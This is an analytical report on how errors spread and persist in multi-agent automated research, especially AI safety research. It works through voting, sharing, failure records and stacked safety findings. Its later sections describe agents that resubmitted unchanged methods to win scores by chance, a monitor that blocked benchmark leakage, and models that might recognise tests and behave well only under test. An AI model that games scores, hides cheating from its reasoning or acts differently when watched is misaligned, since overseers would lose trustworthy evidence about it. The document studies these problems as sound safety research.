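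An agent that sides with the majority would do well against the lying scout but badly in the groups, and an agent that believes every dissenter would do the opposite. Anthropic therefore argues that making agents generally more or less trusting can't solve both problems. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) describes a simulated settlement of simple, rule-following agents, in which one false report led trusting agents to take about 900 useless actions per run and distrusting agents to take none. But the distrusting agents would also have rejected a true report from that source. In another experiment in the same settlement, adding a truthful eyewitness improved the verdicts in 9 of 11 runs.

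Research agents have an advantage over the agents in Anthropic's experiments, because they can often check a disputed fact themselves. Suppose nine agents say that training on easy examples first works, and a tenth says that A's two runs used different seeds. The nine count as one source because they all rely on A's report, while anyone can check the tenth agent's claim in the log within seconds. A reasonable rule is that an agent who disputes a claim by pointing to a checkable fact can pause work that relies on the claim until somebody checks that fact, however many agents disagree. An objection without such a fact stays on record but doesn't stop the work.

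### How much agents should share, and when

A dissenter can help only if somebody is still working on the unpopular idea. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his model, scientists choose between an established method and a new one that is slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better, sees the results of their neighbours in a network, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

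When everyone sees every result, the community agrees on a method quickly, but a few unlucky results can persuade everybody to abandon the new method even though it is better. Nobody then collects more data on it, so the mistake is never corrected. When each scientist sees only two neighbours' results, misleading results spread more slowly and somebody is more likely to keep testing the new method. These communities found the better method more often, but took longer.

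In a simplified example, ten agents choose between an old method that succeeds 50% of the time and a new one that succeeds 60% of the time. The agents don't know the new method's success rate. They think there is a 60% chance that it succeeds 60% of the time and a 40% chance that it succeeds only 40% of the time. One agent tries it ten times. If it succeeds four times or fewer, which happens in about 17% of cases, the new method looks worse than the old one. If the other nine agents read this result before they start, all ten will drop the better method. If every agent instead runs ten trials before they pool all 100 results, they will make this mistake only about 2% of the time. This takes ten times as many trials.

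*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that the benefit Zollman found from restricting sharing appears only when learning is hard, with few scientists, small samples and methods that are nearly equal. In easier conditions, sharing everything is faster and about as reliable. A's comparison is a hard case because it has one noisy run per method and a small gain. The operator can make it easier by requiring more runs per test, which leaves less reason to restrict sharing.

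Experiments on searching for the best solution have also given mixed results. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) describes a simulation by Lazer and Friedman in which sparse networks did better on complex problems. It also describes an experiment by Mason and Watts in which groups of 16 people did better in networks with shorter paths between members. These participants copied each other only partly and imprecisely, which kept enough variety in the group.

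He and colleagues gave the same task, finding the highest point on a hidden landscape, to groups of 16 agents running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Shorter paths helped only when the agents were told to pick their first point at random. By default, they tended to start in the centre. That one-sentence instruction improved the groups' scores by more than three times the difference between the eight networks. Every score in this task was correct, so the experiment shows the value of variety in a search but provides little evidence about false results.

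It still supports a low-overhead rule: an agent should file a first plan or attempt before it can search the store for related work. The operator can also release new results at fixed intervals. He and colleagues cite a study by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer in which intermittent communication could outperform constant contact because it restored independent exploration.

A loop can also combine sharing with independent work. When Anthropic had agents look for software vulnerabilities, 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 vulnerabilities, and agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter as much computing power. In the parts of the code that the separate agents were told to search, the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 vulnerabilities were found by both methods, so each found some that the other missed.

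### Mixing models, labelling confidence and rewarding refutations

Using models from several developers doesn't make their errors independent, as the panel of nine judges showed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree when both are wrong, especially if they come from the same developer, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong. By the earlier formula for correlated reviewers, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

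Voting can even reduce accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so the vote regularly discarded a correct minority answer.

An agent can attach a confidence label such as "verified" without having verified anything, and Xie and colleagues showed how persuasive that word can be. Only the store's software should be able to attach these labels. The labels should also state facts a reader can check, such as "one run per method, not replicated", rather than "high confidence".

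Rewards affect what agents report, even though agents have no careers to advance. If a loop keeps the drafts with the most positive findings, it will produce more positive findings, whether or not they are true. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* argues that rewarding only successes can lead to false progress, while rewarding successes and failures alike dilutes the signal. It proposes having one agent look for successes and another record failures.

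No experiment seems to have tested rewarding research agents for refutations yet. A bonus for every refuted claim would probably encourage bad tests, because testing a claim badly is the easiest way to refute it. It would be safer to credit agents, whatever the result, for completing a replication whose plan a reviewer accepted in advance, and to withdraw the credit if a later check shows that the agent made a mistake.

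### A shared bank of failed experiments

The same paper, from June 2026, describes how such a record of failures could work. After a failed attempt, a curator agent that took no part in it reads the code and logs and writes a short record. The record covers what the research agent tried, what went wrong, whether the failure is local or general, how strongly the result counts against the idea, and what to try next. Before its next experiment, a research agent must accept or reject each record and give a reason.

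On three new questions about a system of wave equations, agents without a bank of earlier results solved none, agents with only the earlier successes solved one, and agents with only the failures solved all three. Methods that worked on a related problem did not always work on the new one, and the failure records showed where they failed. But some of these records also named settings that worked.

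The evidence from 38 scientific coding tasks is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 tasks at first and 12 when it simply tried again. It solved 14 with a record of one failure, 17 with the raw output of its earlier attempts, and 18 with a record distilled from three failures. The distilled record led to one more solved task than the raw output, but that run also had an extra attempt and processed nearly twice as much text.

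A record can also overstate what an experiment ruled out. In one coding task, which was to map brain signals from one person to another, the agent tried three neural networks, and each ran out of time on an ordinary processor. The curator treated them as a single failed approach and recommended linear regression, which passed. This was good advice for that machine, but the networks never finished, so their accuracy is unknown. If a later agent with a faster processor read only that neural networks fail on this task, it would skip an approach that nobody had properly tested.

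Wrong negative results are harder to correct than wrong positive ones. When agents build on a false positive, one of their experiments may expose the error, but a false negative leads them to avoid the idea, so they produce no new evidence about it, as with the abandoned method in Zollman's model.

In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 were true, tests with a power of 0.8 give 875 negative results. Only 20 of these (2.3%) are wrong, but they include a fifth of the true hypotheses. With a power of 0.29, as in the earlier example of a replication with too few runs, 71 of the 100 true hypotheses would go into the bank as failures.

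Retesting every failure would be wasteful. If the first tests had a power of 0.8, retests with the same power would recover one good idea per 55 tests, while testing new ideas finds one per 12 or 13. If the first tests had a power of only 0.29, the same retests would recover one per 16, which is nearly as productive as testing new ideas. The operator should therefore first retest the negative results from the least powerful tests.

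Each record of a negative result needs the number of runs, the smallest gain the test could have detected, and the hardware and time limit. If a run crashed or ran out of time, the store should mark the idea as untested. Other agents can then use the record to decide what to try first without ruling the idea out, and the store can reopen the idea for testing when a limit no longer applies.

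## Why false results may last longer in AI safety research than in capability research

Later work sometimes tests an earlier result without anyone planning it, as when each project on AgentRxiv measured its own score from scratch. This often happens in capability research, which tries to make AI models perform better. Safety research, which tries to make models behave as intended and to find out whether they do, often has no such test. Even if false claims entered both fields at the same rate, they could therefore last much longer in safety research.

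### The argument

Suppose one agent wrongly reports that a training method adds ten points to a model's accuracy, and another wrongly reports that a model is honest even when it could gain by lying. An agent that adopts the training method to raise accuracy will measure accuracy afterwards and probably notice that the ten points are missing. An agent that relies on the honesty claim, for example by letting the model report its own mistakes, may get equally convincing reports whether or not the model is honest.

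Claims about future models are even harder to test. Safety researchers want oversight methods that still work when a model is more capable than its supervisors. They can test a method on today's models, but they can't test it on stronger ones until those exist, and by then developers may already depend on it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a further obstacle: nobody can safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm just to see whether it does. Researchers therefore measure proxies, such as answers to honesty tests or signals inside the model, and somebody has to judge how well these predict behaviour in real use.

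An example with invented rates shows how large the difference could be. Suppose each field adds 100 claims a month to its store, 10 of them false. Each month, agents using the claims find and remove half of the false ones in the capability store but only 5% of those in the safety store. After a year, about 10 false claims remain in the capability store and 87 in the safety store, or 0.9% and 7.5% of the claims in each. The example leaves out later claims that build on false ones, which would probably widen the gap.

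Safety research could also gain less speed from automation. Suppose a capability project takes ten days of research and one day of human checking, while a safety project takes ten days of each. If agents make the research ten times faster and the checking takes as long as before, the capability project shrinks from 11 days to 2 and the safety project from 20 to 11. The first becomes 5.5 times as fast and the second only 1.8 times. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the institute's alignment team, treats this comparison of speeds as a key question. (Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend.)

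Mistakes in safety research may also do more harm. Carlsmith (2025) notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that developers can try again if bad research makes a training run fail, but may not get a second chance if it leads to a flaw in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

### Capability claims that also escape testing

Agent A's claim about easy training examples is a capability claim, and it went uncorrected long enough for D to find three documents consistent with it. The claimed gain of two points is small compared with the noise between runs. An agent that adds the trick to its baseline along with four other changes measures only their combined effect, so a useless trick can stay in the baseline indefinitely.

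Benchmarks can mislead too. If a method fits the peculiarities of one test set, every later project that uses the same test set may confirm the gain. And a good score doesn't show that the explanation for it is correct, so C's account of why easy examples should come first could last as long as any false safety claim.

A large false gain in capability is easier to notice than a small one, and one too small to notice usually does little harm to someone who cares only about the score. But a claim about a model's honesty can be completely wrong and still go unnoticed in ordinary use.

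Carlsmith takes some comfort in the fact that the two fields share problems. Models that cheat on tests or tell people what they want to hear also slow down capability research, so companies have a commercial reason to improve how they evaluate the models' work. Safety researchers could use the same improvements, but Carlsmith warns that these may come too late if companies automate capability research first.

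### Safety problems that have a score

Some safety research has measurable targets. In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known failures in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help).

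For each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. Each score was the share of the original model's shortfall from a perfect result that the method had eliminated. The software combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the model's result on every benchmark to score above zero overall. It also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability. A monitoring model read the code beforehand and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

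The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. According to Anthropic, these closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every failure, the top-ranked method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced almost all the failures when tested with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents difficult situations for another and a judge rates the worst behaviour.

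Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Anthropic's figures for deception, 85% of the gap for the agents and 20% for the people, compare the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

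The study shows that agents can make progress on safety when somebody has built good tests, but that a poor test can easily mislead them. One team saw scores from only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads. Its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse. Without the other two benchmarks, the agents could have reported that their method protects models from prompt injection, and other agents would have had no score showing otherwise. Three more teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and on average their winning methods made almost no difference to scores on benchmarks they had not seen.

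Even with several benchmarks, the top scores were less informative than they looked. On deception, the winning method did no better in the Petri audit than a mid-ranked one. The check on general ability was also loose. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but the methods passed because the samples were too small to rule out chance.

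The researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, none of which became a reported result. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping it would score higher by chance. Anthropic believes it caught most of the cheating because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, and cautions that future models might not.

In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent optimised the Petri score directly, so the 65% is weaker evidence about behaviour in unfamiliar situations than the Petri results in the main study. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent that reduced measurable failures, including sycophancy and political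 bias.

On Anthropic's blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner called the August study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, which fits the evidence better. Rare or new failures may have no benchmark for agents to work on. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. For this reason, the researchers worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

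### Research that nobody can test in time

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" work by whether a score improved and "normal science" by experiments and mathematics, but they can evaluate "conceptual research" only by thinking and arguing. He is fairly optimistic about automating safety experiments because researchers can look inside a model and run tests at computer speed, often with less computing power than capability experiments require. He worries most about conceptual work, which includes judging whether a safety case holds together.

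His plan is to automate the experiments first and use them to improve how everything else is evaluated. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reach those results with the model's help, using different oversight methods. Since the right answers are known, the experiment would show which methods help people judge work they don't fully understand.

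Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic, even about agents that aren't trying to sabotage anything. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", from which the model under test could infer that it is being tested. And if agents begin to design the metrics for safety, a flaw in one metric will affect all the research that optimises for it.

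The two sides agree that some judgements can't be tested directly, but they disagree about how much can be learned from tasks that can be. Carlsmith would train an agent on easy problems, see whether it also does well on harder ones that people can still check, and use the result to predict its performance on problems they can't check. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can directly measure whether that prediction is right. Carlsmith's experiments would make the prediction better informed but wouldn't remove this objection.

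Some evidence on hard-to-notice errors comes from outside safety research. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and all the reviewers together caught 93, which suggests that different systems miss different errors. But the seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Reviewers may likewise overlook an assumption that a safety study never states, since it is also missing from the text. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the combined reviews may also have flagged many sound passages.

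### Ten findings behind one safety judgement

Unstated assumptions matter most when a decision depends on many findings. Suppose a company has ten findings about a new model, each 95% likely to be sound, with independent errors. If its safety judgement needs all ten, the probability that all ten are sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If any one sound finding is enough, the judgement is unsupported only when all ten fail, which has a probability of 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

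Now suppose the ten findings come from honesty tests that all assume the model can't distinguish a test from real use. If it can, it might behave well in every test and lie afterwards. Let g be the chance that this shared premise is false, in which case all ten findings are unsound. If each finding is still 95% likely to be sound overall, then:

chance that all ten hold = (1 − g) × [0.95 / (1 − g)]¹⁰

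chance that all ten fail = g + (1 − g) × [1 − 0.95 / (1 − g)]¹⁰

| Chance that the shared premise is false | All ten hold | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| No shared premise | 60% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1% | 66% | 1% |
| 5% (the only source of error) | 95% | 5% |

A shared premise makes it more likely that all ten findings are true, because errors tend to occur together. This helps a judgement that needs every finding to be true, but greatly weakens one that relies on the findings to back each other up. If the premise has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that all ten findings are false rises from one in ten trillion to one in a hundred, and further studies with the same premise cannot lower it below that. In the last row, the ten findings are always either all true or all false, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single study.

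A study that doesn't depend on the premise is far more useful. If it is 95% likely to be sound and its errors are independent of the other studies' errors, adding it reduces the chance that every study fails from 1% to 0.05%.

The risk of error may be higher than the table suggests, because the 95% figure for each finding is often calculated on the assumption that the model can't recognise a test. If that assumption has only an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten findings hold falls from 60% to 48%, and the chance that all ten fail is at least 20%.

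Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, in which ten papers all support the conclusion that a new model isn't scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. All ten rely on one theory of how agents behave. Provenance records can show that studies share data or code, but not that they share an unwritten assumption. The links between studies can also change suddenly, since one new ability in a model could invalidate many earlier findings at once. Basing the judgement on a few key papers would make the links easier to see, but the judgement would then depend on who chose the papers.

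This problem arose in a real safety case, Google DeepMind's argument that its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of that argument. The reviewers asked how much more likely each set of test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The tests of situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own circumstances, moderately supported the narrow claim that current models don't reliably show the particular behaviours tested. They only weakly supported the stronger claims about stealth and situational awareness in real use, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026).

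The reviewers found the exercise valuable but the resulting numbers not directly useful, because the probabilities were highly subjective and the evidence overlapped. The main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use. More precise arithmetic could not settle these disagreements.

Using different kinds of evidence helps only if they don't share a weakness. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) cites earlier research on why diverse evidence need not give independent support. For instance, researchers might use the same examples of lying to build both a behavioural test and a detector that reads a model's internal signals. Both could then miss a kind of lie that wasn't among those examples.

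The amount of testing sets another limit. By the earlier rule for audits, ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) suggests calculating a ceiling on the confidence that each type of evidence can justify. A safety case would be unsound if it claimed more confidence than the combined ceiling. The paper leaves open how to combine the ceilings and whether the idea would work for real safety cases.

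Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a technique from existing safety cases, the Bayesian belief network, which maps how uncertainties depend on one another. They also propose having agents forecast related events whose outcomes are already known, to test whether they combine dependent evidence correctly. An operator can start more simply by listing the assumptions behind each finding and grouping the findings that share one. If all ten honesty tests assume that the model can't recognise a test, the next experiment should check that assumption before anyone runs another honesty test.
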